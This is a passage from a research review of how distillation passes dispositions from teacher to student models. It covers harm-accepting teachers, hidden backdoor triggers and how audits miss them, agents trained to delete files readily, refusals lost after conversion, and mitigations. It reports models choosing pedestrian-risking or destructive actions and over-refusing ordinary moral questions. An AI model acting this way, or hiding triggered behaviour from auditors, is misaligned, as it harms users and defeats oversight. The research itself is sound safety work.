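Capability also transferred to the students. On MMLU-Pro science questions that were not in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.5% to 57.9% with the harm-accepting teacher and to 56.0% with the harm-avoiding one. Ministral rose from 38.6% to 44.5% with either. Granite started at 60.2% and gained about four points with either teacher. That gain was not statistically significant, but its smaller gains in other subjects were. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to prefer one teacher over the other.

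### A bad influence that looks like an improvement

Every student became 10 to 21 points more cautious after learning from the original Qwen3-32B. The original model avoided harm more often than any of the untrained students, so the students may have been moving towards its behaviour. Better reasoning might also have made them more cautious.

This general rise hid most of the harm-accepting teacher's influence. Granite avoided the harm in 24.1% of scenarios before it learned from that teacher and in 28.1% afterwards. A developer who tested it before and after would conclude that distillation had made it slightly safer, even though the same training with the original teacher would have brought it to 44.7%. No student of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher became significantly less cautious than it was before distillation. To detect the influence, the developer would need to compare the student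 with one trained by a different teacher, which ordinary safety testing doesn't include.

The students seem to have understood the scenarios. In one, an AI that manages a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and the same risk. The student trained on the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes and said that leading organisations had already adopted similar strategies. The other student chose safety. This is only one example, but the two students seem to have different priorities.

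Like the teachers, the students differed in more than how they treated harm to people. When only property was at risk, Qwen2.5-7B chose the operational goal 95.3% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 85.4% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding one. So the harm-avoiding teacher also passed on some caution that a developer might not want.

The students did not rank consistently on refusal tests. On HarmBench, where a lower score means fewer harmful requests fulfilled, the harm-avoiding teacher's student did better than its counterpart for Ministral (29.5% against 39.0%), slightly better for Granite (5.5% against 7.0%) and slightly worse for Qwen2.5-7B (22.0% against 20.5%). The teachers barely differed on this test, so there was little difference to pass on to the students.

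Tang and Yen also tested whether the difference extends to tool use. In PropensityBench, an agent's approved tool keeps failing while the pressure to finish rises, and a tool with an openly harmful name would complete the task. Among scenarios where a Granite student used any tool, it used the harmful one 74.7% of the time when trained by the harm-accepting teacher and 68.1% when trained by the harm-avoiding one. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 30.6% and 25.5%. This evidence is weaker than the ManagerBench results because the Granite result depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios, and the two Qwen students differed greatly in how often they used any tool.

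### The same student can resist one teacher and follow another

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which differed by 26.8 points. The resulting transfer ratios were much lower:

| Student | Qwen3-32B teachers | Mistral teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.48 | 0.22 |

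Granite's choices hardly depended on which Mistral teacher it had. It avoided harm in 30.3% of scenarios after distillation from the harm-accepting teacher and 30.7% after the harm-avoiding one. Its score in subjects outside science still rose by three to four points. For this pairing, distillation transferred some capability and almost none of the disposition, which is what a developer under the hypothetical rule would want.

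But Granite's architecture can't be the reason, because the same model acquired three quarters of the difference between the Qwen teachers. Coming from the same company doesn't explain the pattern either, because Ministral acquired less from the Mistral teachers than Qwen2.5-7B did, even though Ministral and Mistral-Small share a developer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

This variation makes any single failure of transfer hard to interpret. If a lab had paired the Mistral teachers with a state-space student and got a ratio of 0.01, it might well have attributed the failure to the architecture.

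The study also has no student that starts from the teacher's weights, so it can't show how much changing families reduced the transfer. Qwen2.5-7B is the student closest to the teacher, Qwen3-32B, since they have the same maker and nearly the same vocabulary. Granite is therefore the more convincing case of transfer between families.

### When the teacher only gives scores

The disposition also transferred in an on-policy version, where Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the 6,943 questions and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored them. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4% with the harm-accepting one. For Granite, the figures were 42.5% and 33.4%. The difference was significant in every run when the students reasoned step by step.

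These gaps are about a quarter of the gap between the teachers. But the on-policy runs used a tenth of the learning rate, and Tang and Yen did not tune the settings, so the smaller gaps don't show that on-policy distillation is safer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-accepting teacher caused the whole difference, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher behaved almost identically to students of the original model.

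Granite splits text differently from Qwen3-32B, so Tang and Yen matched chunks of text using the method Niu and colleagues had proposed. For each chunk, the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to what the student had written. Part of the teacher's disposition transferred even without its probabilities for alternative text, though methods that preserve those may transfer more.

Granite's exam scores were lower than the untrained model's in all nine on-policy runs. Longer answers may explain part of the drop, since about 7% to 13% of the trained students' answers contained no readable final choice. Still, Granite acquired some of the disposition without any measured gain in capability, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

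Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied on-policy distillation with more harmful teachers. They fine-tuned each teacher on bad answers of one kind, such as medical advice, which made it give harmful or untruthful answers on other topics too. The student started from the same model the teacher was fine-tuned from, so these experiments cover only models that share both a family and starting weights.

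The students trained on 240 ordinary prompts, with several answers to each. With Qwen3-14B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 49.8% of the time on average. The rate was 27.1% for students trained on the teachers' text, from which the researchers had removed any bad answers. It was 38.9% for on-policy students and 39.7% for students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities on fixed text. Llama and OLMo models showed much the same pattern. Askin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which may be why on-policy distillation transferred more than training on text did here, but less in the Granite and Qwen2.5-7B experiments.

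Askin and colleagues tested whether the teacher merely encouraged bad answers that the student already gave occasionally. When they discarded such answers before each training step, the final rates hardly changed. With Llama, for example, the rate was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it.

They also varied which model wrote the training text while the teacher supplied the probabilities. On a smaller set of tests, a Qwen3-14B student reached 62.4% when trained on its teacher's text, 59.9% on text from an OLMo model and 58.9% on text from a Llama model. The OLMo and Llama models had received the same bad fine-tuning as the teacher. So text from another family made little difference, as long as the probabilities came from a teacher that shared the student's starting weights.

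The type of question mattered much more. An on-policy Llama student that practised on 7,500 mathematics problems reached 24.5%, compared with 67.2% for one that practised on the ordinary prompts and 6.7% for the untrained model. The rate was 21.8% even when the student matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the official solutions to mathematics problems. A company that distils only mathematics would probably take on less of a teacher's misalignment, but Askin and colleagues give it no reason to expect to avoid misalignment entirely.

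### Agents that learn to delete

An agent's training data includes actions as well as text. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts readily, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe". They trained a student on the rest and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step.

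In the main setting, teacher and student were both Llama-3.1-8B, so the result does not show whether dispositions cross between families. Averaged over three training runs, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The individual runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any one run.

Part of the rise did not come from the teacher's preference for deletion. One control teacher was trained on random harmless tasks, and its student reached 16.4%. Another was trained on the original deletion tasks with reversible tools in place of the destructive ones, and its student reached 6.9%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the short plans taught students to commit to an action immediately, and that some of those actions happened to be destructive.

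They therefore built a second setting in which the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions changed simulated files and accounts. The biased teacher's student chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of episodes, 20.0 percentage points more than the control student, whose teacher had reversible tools. About a third of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% of the control's. This is the better evidence that the trait itself passed to the student, but the teacher and student were again both Llama-3.1-8B.

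The only cross-family pair was a Llama-3.1-8B teacher and a Qwen2.5-7B student. The student's deletion rate rose 9.3 points, from 16.2% before training to an average of 25.5%. The individual runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one fell well below the rate before training. Dang and colleagues report no control teacher for this pair. In the Llama experiments, a teacher with no preference for deletion raised the rate by 15.2 points, so a rise of 9.3 could easily be a side effect of distillation.

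A test with shell commands gave a larger cross-family effect. The teacher had learned to use `chmod` first, which changes file permissions, and its Qwen student did so in 45% of trials, compared with none before training. That test had only 20 tasks, and the habit is not harmful in itself.

Sentiments can also cross families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found this with teachers that favoured subjects such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom.

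### A different family is not a different architecture

None of the main experiments replaced attention with another form of computation. Qwen, Llama and Ministral models are transformers. Granite-4.1-8B is less clear, because Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* describes the previous generation as a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. But IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes the newer models as dense and decoder-only, which usually describes an ordinary transformer, and says their architecture is simpler than that of a leading model from the previous generation. The imprinting experiments therefore test the effect of changing model family, but not of changing architecture.

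Tang and colleagues, who studied how subliminal learning develops in pretraining, come closest to filling the gap. They report that a hidden preference can pass between base models with different architectures. How much this matters depends on how different the architectures are, which can range from a small change in a transformer's layers to the removal of attention. The preferences were also much simpler than an attitude to risk. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer between two models can depend on which one is the teacher, so a result for a transformer teacher may not hold when the transformer is the student.

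Granite differed from Qwen3-32B in its tokenizer, starting weights and pretraining data, but still took on most of the difference between the two teachers. A company therefore can't count on a separate origin to protect its approved transformer. Any protection would have to come from the difference in architecture.

Using a student from a different model family seems unlikely to block a disposition that shows in the teacher's ordinary worked solutions. The student's loss depends on the teacher's text, whatever network produced it, and a simple preference takes up very little memory. But this argument rests on how distillation works, and nobody appears to have tested it with teachers that have opposite dispositions and a student without attention layers.

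A good test could use Granite 4.0, which VentureBeat reports includes two models with three billion weights each, the hybrid H-Micro and the transformer-only Micro. A researcher could train both on the two sets of answers from the Qwen3-32B copies and compare their transfer ratios. Tang and Yen needed less than two hours on one GPU to fine-tune each of their larger students, so three runs of each combination, 12 in all, should take less than a day. The researcher would first have to check that the two models had similar pretraining. The hybrid keeps some attention, so the result might not apply to a pure state-space model.

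To match the hypothetical rule, the researcher should also reverse the roles. They could give two copies of a larger Granite 4.0 hybrid opposite attitudes to risk and distil each into both small models.

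## Which behaviours does distillation fail to carry over?

The attitude to risk that Tang and Yen passed between model families was general enough to affect how a teacher answered science questions. Many behaviours are narrower. A model may refuse only requests for help with a crime, or misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase, and its other output gives little sign of either habit. A student trained on that other output may not acquire the habit. This helps the company if its unfamiliar teacher has a hidden fault, but hurts it if it was relying on the teacher's refusals.

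### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Researchers plant backdoors in teachers so that they know what to look for in the students. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a backdoor with knowledge of a benchmark. They trained some teachers on questions from GPQA or from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, either Qwen or Gemma, and was the same size or smaller.

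The researchers distilled each teacher in four ways. The training data was either number sequences or answers to everyday prompts from Dolly, a public dataset, and the student learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. Each training set had 3,000 examples, none of which contained the benchmark questions or demonstrated the backdoor. The table gives percentages averaged over four students.

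| Training signal | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Triggered requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Text, numbers | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| Probabilities, numbers | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| Text, Dolly | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 |
| Probabilities, Dolly | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 |

The last column is for the trigger that transferred best. Across all four triggers tested, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% before distillation and at least 98.5% for their teachers. One Gemma student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on Dolly prompts refused 85.5% of triggered requests.

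The evidence that students picked up benchmark knowledge from their teachers' number sequences is mixed. GPQA has only 198 questions, and the students scored near chance before training. After training on number sequences, the smallest Qwen student scored 29.8% with a GPQA-trained teacher and 28.3% with an ordinary one, a difference of three questions. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger, because the same student scored 56.3% with an ARC-trained teacher and 47.4% with an ordinary one. The Gemma students' ARC scores changed by less than a point, but training on ARC had not improved the Gemma teacher either (it scored 89.4% before and 88.6% after). Most of the results come from a single training run.

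Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how widely each property affects the teacher's output. One can make this precise by asking how well an observer could tell from $N$ answers whether the teacher has a certain behaviour. The expected evidence, in nats, is

$$E = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{with}}(\cdot \mid x_n) \,\|\, p_{\text{without}}(\cdot \mid x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is a prompt, and the two distributions are over the answers of a teacher with the behaviour and an otherwise identical teacher without it. If a backdoor is perfectly hidden, the two distributions are the same for every prompt that lacks the trigger, so each of those prompts adds zero. The company's 100,000 answers would then contain no evidence of the backdoor, and no student could learn it from them, whatever its architecture. A general attitude to risk might add only 0.01 nats per answer, but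 that would total 1,000 nats over the whole set.

Real backdoors have some effect even when the trigger is absent. Without a trigger, the backdoored Gemma teachers refused 2.0% to 2.5% of requests, compared with 1.5% before the researchers planted the backdoor. The backdoor was less well hidden in the Qwen teachers, which refused about 5%. Changes this small can be hard to detect in the text a teacher generates. Suppose a backdoor raises the probability that an ordinary answer begins with an apology from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. In 3,000 answers, the expected number of apologies rises from 0.3 to 1.5, which is hard to tell from chance. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities is trained directly on the higher probability for all 3,000 prompts.

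The trigger that transferred best was also the most similar to the Dolly prompts. But with the other three triggers, the larger Gemma student still refused 41.5% to 46.0% of triggered requests after matching probabilities on Dolly. In all eight comparisons on Dolly, the same-size student acquired more of the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities than the smaller student did. Shared starting weights may have helped, since the same-size students began as copies of the model that the researchers had turned into the teacher, but the difference in size could also explain the result. The 85.5% may overstate the risk for a transformer with a separate origin.

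### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

A student can also learn a backdoor directly from its training data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?*, using pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The backdoor paired a rare two-letter trigger with a fixed refusal sentence. Of the 3,000 training prompts, 150 contained the trigger, as might happen if an attacker could influence some of a developer's prompt sources. The teacher answered all the prompts, and the student learned from the teacher's text and probabilities. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students saw human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the refusal sentence after the triggered ones.

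Counting refusals would not have been enough, because a student might refuse after any odd string of letters. Sumit and colleagues therefore measured selectivity:

$$S = A - \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_6}{6}$$

$A$ is the rate at which the model refuses when the exact trigger is present, and each $C$ is its refusal rate for one of six other two-letter strings. For example, the Qwen teachers trained with the trigger in random positions refused 96% of the time with the trigger and 51% with the other strings, so their selectivity was 0.45. Their students refused 16% of the time with the trigger and 19% with the other strings, a selectivity of −0.03. The students also refused 12% of ordinary requests, so they had learned to refuse somewhat more often but not to recognise the trigger.

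| Student | Position of the trigger | Selectivity with a teacher | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. Replacing the teacher would therefore have changed very little, and an auditor who found the same backdoor in teacher and student could not conclude from that alone that one had passed it to the other. When the trigger's position varied, the teacher made a large difference for Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

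The smallest student, Qwen, needed its teacher even for triggers at the end. Most of the teacher's help came from its text, since students trained on the text alone reached a selectivity of 0.398. The useful part of that text was the 2,850 ordinary answers, because the triggered prompts had the same refusal sentence with or without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit its teacher's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity for the few triggered examples.

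When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts from the data, selectivity fell to within 0.004 of zero in every family. This appears to conflict with the results of Mansurov and colleagues, whose students acquired backdoors that their training data never demonstrated. One possible reason is that Sumit and colleagues' students did not share their teachers' base models. Another is that Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact refusal sentence, so they may have missed some transfer. Mansurov and colleagues found that students usually paraphrased the refusal, and that a search for the exact wording would have found no refusals even from the student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests. De Muri and colleagues also found that some backdoors survive distillation.

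An auditor can also miss a backdoor by testing the trigger in the wrong position. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of requests when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests. When the trigger came at the end, as it did in their training data, the students refused 85% to 88%. A test with the trigger in the middle would have suggested that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

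Training only on the teacher's text therefore gives the company some protection against rare faults, as long as its prompts never trigger them. The company can't easily check this, because the teacher is unvetted and nobody knows what triggers its faults. Those triggers may also be common. A teacher that cuts corners whenever a program's tests run slowly could do so in thousands of programming answers.

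### Refusals depend on a condition too

Like a backdoor, a model's refusal of harmful requests appears only on certain inputs. If none of the company's 100,000 questions is harmful, the answers contain no refusals for the student to copy. The student may have had its own safety training, but further training changes the weights its refusals depend on, and nothing in the new data helps to preserve that behaviour.

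Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same kind. The table shows their averages for models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, in percent. (Toxicity is an automatic score on the same scale.)

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.91 | 10.50 |
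| Toxicity after neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14 | 52.49 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 |
| Leaks of personal data under attack | 96.53 | 49.70 |

The distilled models were worse on most of these measures but much better at protecting personal data. When the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose such data, they leaked it 5.12% of the time, compared with 22.36% for the instruction-tuned models. But they became worse at refusing the right requests. They declined almost a third of ordinary moral questions, while the safety score on harmful requests fell from 80% to 20% in a separate comparison.

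Some students may never have had the safety training they appear to have lost, because Kini and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one that was not necessarily the model the student had started from. The company would face a similar practical problem either way, since the student would reach its users without reliable refusals.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, similarly found that simple distillation for reasoning generally weakened safety, whether or not the student wrote out its reasoning before answering. But it also suggests that the teacher may not be the only cause. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 3.1 times as often, with no change to its weights. Learning to reason at length might therefore weaken a student's refusals even if the teacher's refusals were excellent. However,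 reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-OSS models harder to attack.

The purpose of the distillation also matters. *aiXamine* (2026) compared two distilled versions of Qwen2.5-14B on adversarial robustness, roughly how well a model copes with inputs designed to mislead it. Distillation from DeepSeek's R1, which focused on reasoning, made robustness collapse. A method that Cogito's makers use, which focuses on following instructions, improved it. The R1 version's internal states were also almost unrelated in direction to the original model's, while the Cogito version's remained close. Both versions had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference in robustness.

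### Safety training after a change of architecture

A converted hybrid inherits most of its teacher's weights, so some of the safety training probably survives. However, Chen and colleagues warn that HALO may weaken alignment, and they consider this a shortcoming of all existing methods for converting models into hybrids. They say that how to recover the lost behaviour efficiently remains an open question.

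One proposed explanation for the loss of refusals is that HALO trains on web text, where an assistant has almost no reason to refuse. Even when the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every token, it does so only on this kind of text. The layer-matching step uses similar text, so a new layer might imitate the old one well on an encyclopaedia article but badly on a request for stolen passwords, and neither step would correct the difference.

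Nobody appears to have published refusal rates from before and after such a conversion. Testing this would take little work because Chen and colleagues have released their converted models, so a researcher could give the same harmful requests to one of them and to the Qwen3 model it came from. The researcher would also need to train an unconverted copy of Qwen3 on the same web text, because the extra training alone could explain any drop in refusals.

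Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, comes close to this question but doesn't answer it, because the small pretrained model it used, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, had not been through the usual assistant training and so had few refusals to lose. Bao converted 21 of the model's 28 attention layers, then taught the resulting hybrid a fixed persona. Its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, stayed about the same (41.3% before and 41.8% after), so a hybrid can learn at least this kind of behaviour after conversion. But its refusals were unstable when the software sampled its answers at random.

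Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested robustness in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* and found that state-space models can also have weaknesses that transformers lack. Even a developer who preserved all of the teacher's safety training would therefore have to test the converted model for new problems.

### How good scores can hide the damage

Bao's model shows how misleading perplexity can be. After conversion and 57 million tokens of distillation, it scored 28.8% on C-Eval, where guessing gives 25% and its teacher scored about 50.6%. Yet its perplexity looked only modestly worse than the teacher's, at about 18.9 compared with 16.6.

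To find out what had gone wrong, Bao wrote 161 new multiple-choice questions and asked each one four times, moving the right answer to a different letter each time. The converted model chose "A" 81% of the time. On 106 of the questions it chose the same letter in all four versions, so it got three of the four wrong. A further 1,000 training steps, mostly on multiple-choice questions, raised its C-Eval score to 41.3%. The model evidently still had much of the knowledge, but it had lost the ability to match an answer to its letter, which the web text it was trained on had rarely required.

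Adding multiple-choice tests to perplexity may not solve this problem. These tests usually rely on likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator supplies the possible answers and counts the one the model considers most probable, so the model never has to write an answer itself. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models perform when they must write their own answers. According to Bao's account of the results, one converted student with seven billion weights came within 0.2 points of its teacher under likelihood scoring, but fell 20.8 points behind when both models had to generate their answers.

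Small errors accumulate when a model writes. Suppose one student makes an unrecoverable mistake at one token in 10,000, and another at one token in 1,000. The first will complete a 1,000-token answer without such a mistake 90% of the time, and the second only 37% of the time. Their average predictions on fixed text might be almost equally good, because mistakes are rare for both. Likelihood scoring also doesn't detect a loss of confidence that leaves the ranking unchanged. A student that assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 25% to the next best gets the same score as a teacher that assigns them 90% and 5%.

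Refusals are even easier to miss, because the model often settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its answer. Suppose the teacher begins a refusal with a probability of 0.99 when it gets a harmful request, and the converted student does so with a probability of only 0.5. The forward KL divergence at that token is

$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

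If one token in 100,000 of the training text is a decision of this kind, the student's failure adds only 0.0000064 nats to the average loss. Bao's model differed from its teacher by 0.128 nats on ordinary text, about 20,000 times as much. A student could therefore lose half its refusals without any visible effect on the loss, and training to reduce that loss would do almost nothing to restore them. The developer can notice the problem only by giving the student harmful requests and letting it write its answers.

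### Refusals can cross when the training exposes them

The losses don't mean that refusal is unusually hard to distil. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The teacher is a copy of the student with its internal states shifted towards refusal. With Qwen2.5-7B, attacks on this teacher succeeded about 0.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a teacher that was only instructed to be safe. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL, perhaps because the student needed to commit to a refusal.

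Such training can focus on very few tokens. In SafeSteer's experiments, applying the correction to the whole vocabulary instead of a small set of safety-related tokens made the student noticeably worse at mathematics and programming. *EOPSA* (2026) instead selects positions in the text, and trains on about 1% of the tokens that ordinary self-distillation would use. It reports better safety than the usual alternatives across several models. With R1-7B, presumably one of R1's distilled students, reasoning scores rose by 0.05 points.

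Both methods use a teacher derived from the student, so the two models share an architecture, a tokenizer and nearly all their weights. This is the easiest case, and refusals might transfer less well from an unfamiliar model. The contrast with the conversion studies is still informative, because their web text rarely gives a model a reason to refuse, whereas these methods train it at the points where it has to decide whether to refuse.

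Whether a behaviour carries over therefore depends on how often the training data expose it and whether the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities or only its text, not on whether the behaviour is wanted. If the company's 100,000 questions include no harmful requests, its transformer probably won't learn the teacher's refusals or any fault that needs a rare trigger, but it may still learn an attitude that slightly affects every answer. The company could add harmful requests to expose the refusals, but the student would then also learn from the unvetted teacher's other responses to them, including any that comply.

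## What reduces the dispositions a student inherits?

A company that depends on an unvetted teacher can still limit what its transformer student learns by changing the teacher's answers before training, having the student skip parts of them, or correcting the student afterwards. Tang and Yen tried all of these on students of their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies of Qwen3-32B. Several methods weakened the teacher's influence with little loss of accuracy, but most require a trusted model or knowledge of which disposition to look for.

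### Skipping the tokens where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues found that in number sequences, hidden preferences pass to the student mainly through divergence tokens. Tang and Yen tested whether the same is true of worked solutions. For each token in one teacher's answer, they gave both teachers the preceding text. They marked the token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer ranked it first and the other teacher ranked a different token first. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, about 2% of tokens qualified, or roughly 76,000 of 3.7 million.

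The student still read the marked tokens, but the training loss excluded them. This reduced the gap in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Excluding the same number of random tokens left the gaps at 27.1 and 26.1 points, so training on fewer tokens can't explain the drop. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly.

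The Granite result is more convincing. Without skipping, Qwen2.5-7B's gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points over three training runs, so the 19.6 with skipping could be ordinary variation. Granite's gap without skipping never fell below 16.7.

The size of the gap also doesn't show which student changed. A developer worried about a reckless teacher needs the harm-accepting teacher's student to improve, and the method helped only one of the two models tested. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0% of scenarios after ordinary training on that teacher's answers, and in 31.7% when it skipped the divergence tokens. Nearly all of the reduction in its gap came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student becoming less cautious. Granite's harm-accepting student did improve, from 28.1% to 36.8%, about halfway to the 44.7% of a student taught by the original Qwen3-32B.

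A person could not have found these tokens by reading the answers. The 40 most common divergence tokens for each teacher are mostly punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "with", and none refers to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. Deleting particular words would therefore remove a lot of harmless text.

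To find the positions, a developer needs a second teacher that differs from the first in its disposition and little else. Tang and Yen had one because they made both teachers. An unrelated model would also differ from the developer's unfamiliar teacher in style and in how it solves problems, and skipping those positions would lose some of the capability the developer wants. The developer could instead fine-tune a copy of the teacher towards the opposite disposition, but it would need the teacher's weights and would have to know which disposition to reverse.

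Even with an ideal second teacher, the method misses smaller differences. Suppose one teacher gives "may" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. Both rank it first, so "may" doesn't count as a divergence token, but the first teacher will write it more often over thousands of answers. This is probably one reason a significant gap remained in both students.

### Rewriting or replacing the answers

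If a teacher passes on a disposition through its word choices, a developer might try to reduce it by having another model paraphrase the teacher's answers. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen3-32B teachers' answers, keeping the meaning and the final line. They then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine pairings of rewriter and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers remained significantly more cautious than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two of the rewriters.

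| Student | Original answers | Rewritten by Ministral-8B | Rewritten by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.2 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

The students kept most of their gains in science, except for Granite when Ministral rewrote the answers.

The rewriter added its own influence, so a smaller gap did not always mean a safer student. After Ministral rewrote the harm-accepting teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 7.9% of scenarios, down from 31.0%. The original teacher's answers had raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35.3% to 45.6%, but they lowered it to 20.8% after Ministral rewrote them. Ministral was the least cautious of the untrained models, which may explain the effect. But Granite was also less cautious than Qwen2.5-7B, and its rewriting of the original teacher's answers raised Qwen2.5-7B to 53.8%. A company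 would therefore have to test a rewriter's effect on its student, because the rewriter's own score does not reliably predict that effect.

Paraphrasing the answers with Qwen2.5-7B also left in place more than 90% of the words from the original divergence positions. About two thirds were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of words from random positions where the teachers had agreed.

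Replacing some of the training answers worked better. When half came from the original Qwen3-32B and half from the harm-accepting copy, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 47.4% of the time, about the same as a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. Granite needed three quarters of its answers from the original teacher to reach that point. Accuracy did not change significantly for either student.

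The original Qwen3-32B was as capable as the harm-accepting copy, though, and a company with a trusted teacher that good would not need an unvetted one. A more realistic version would take the easier answers from a weaker trusted model and only the hardest from the unvetted teacher. That might help less, because the student would still get all its most advanced training from the unvetted teacher.

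Other choices about training data and procedure may matter too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that some training choices reduced the transfer of a harmless preference while keeping the student's gains in mathematics.

### Correcting the student afterwards

Developers often finish a model's training with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In the common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for each pair is

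$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{q(y^+ \mid x)}{q_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{q(y^- \mid x)}{q_0(y^- \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $q_0$ the student before this stage, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the student to $q_0$. The loss falls as the student shifts towards the preferred answer relative to $q_0$, so two students that start with different attitudes can both reach a low loss and still have different attitudes afterwards.

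Tang and Yen used 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, for a general version of DPO. For a targeted version, GPT-5.6 wrote 5,000 decisions like those in ManagerBench. Half favoured protecting people over the operational goal, and half favoured the goal when only property was at risk. Tang and Yen also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows how often each student avoided harm, in percent.

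| Training after distillation | Qwen2.5-7B, original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, original teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 44.7 | 28.1 |
| General DPO | 52.1 | 39.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Targeted DPO | 54.0 | 38.9 | 62.6 | 55.0 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

Both versions of DPO made every student more cautious, but the harm-accepting teacher's students remained less cautious than the original teacher's. After general DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student scored well above the 44.7% that the original teacher's Granite student had reached without DPO. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student was still below the corresponding 45.6%.

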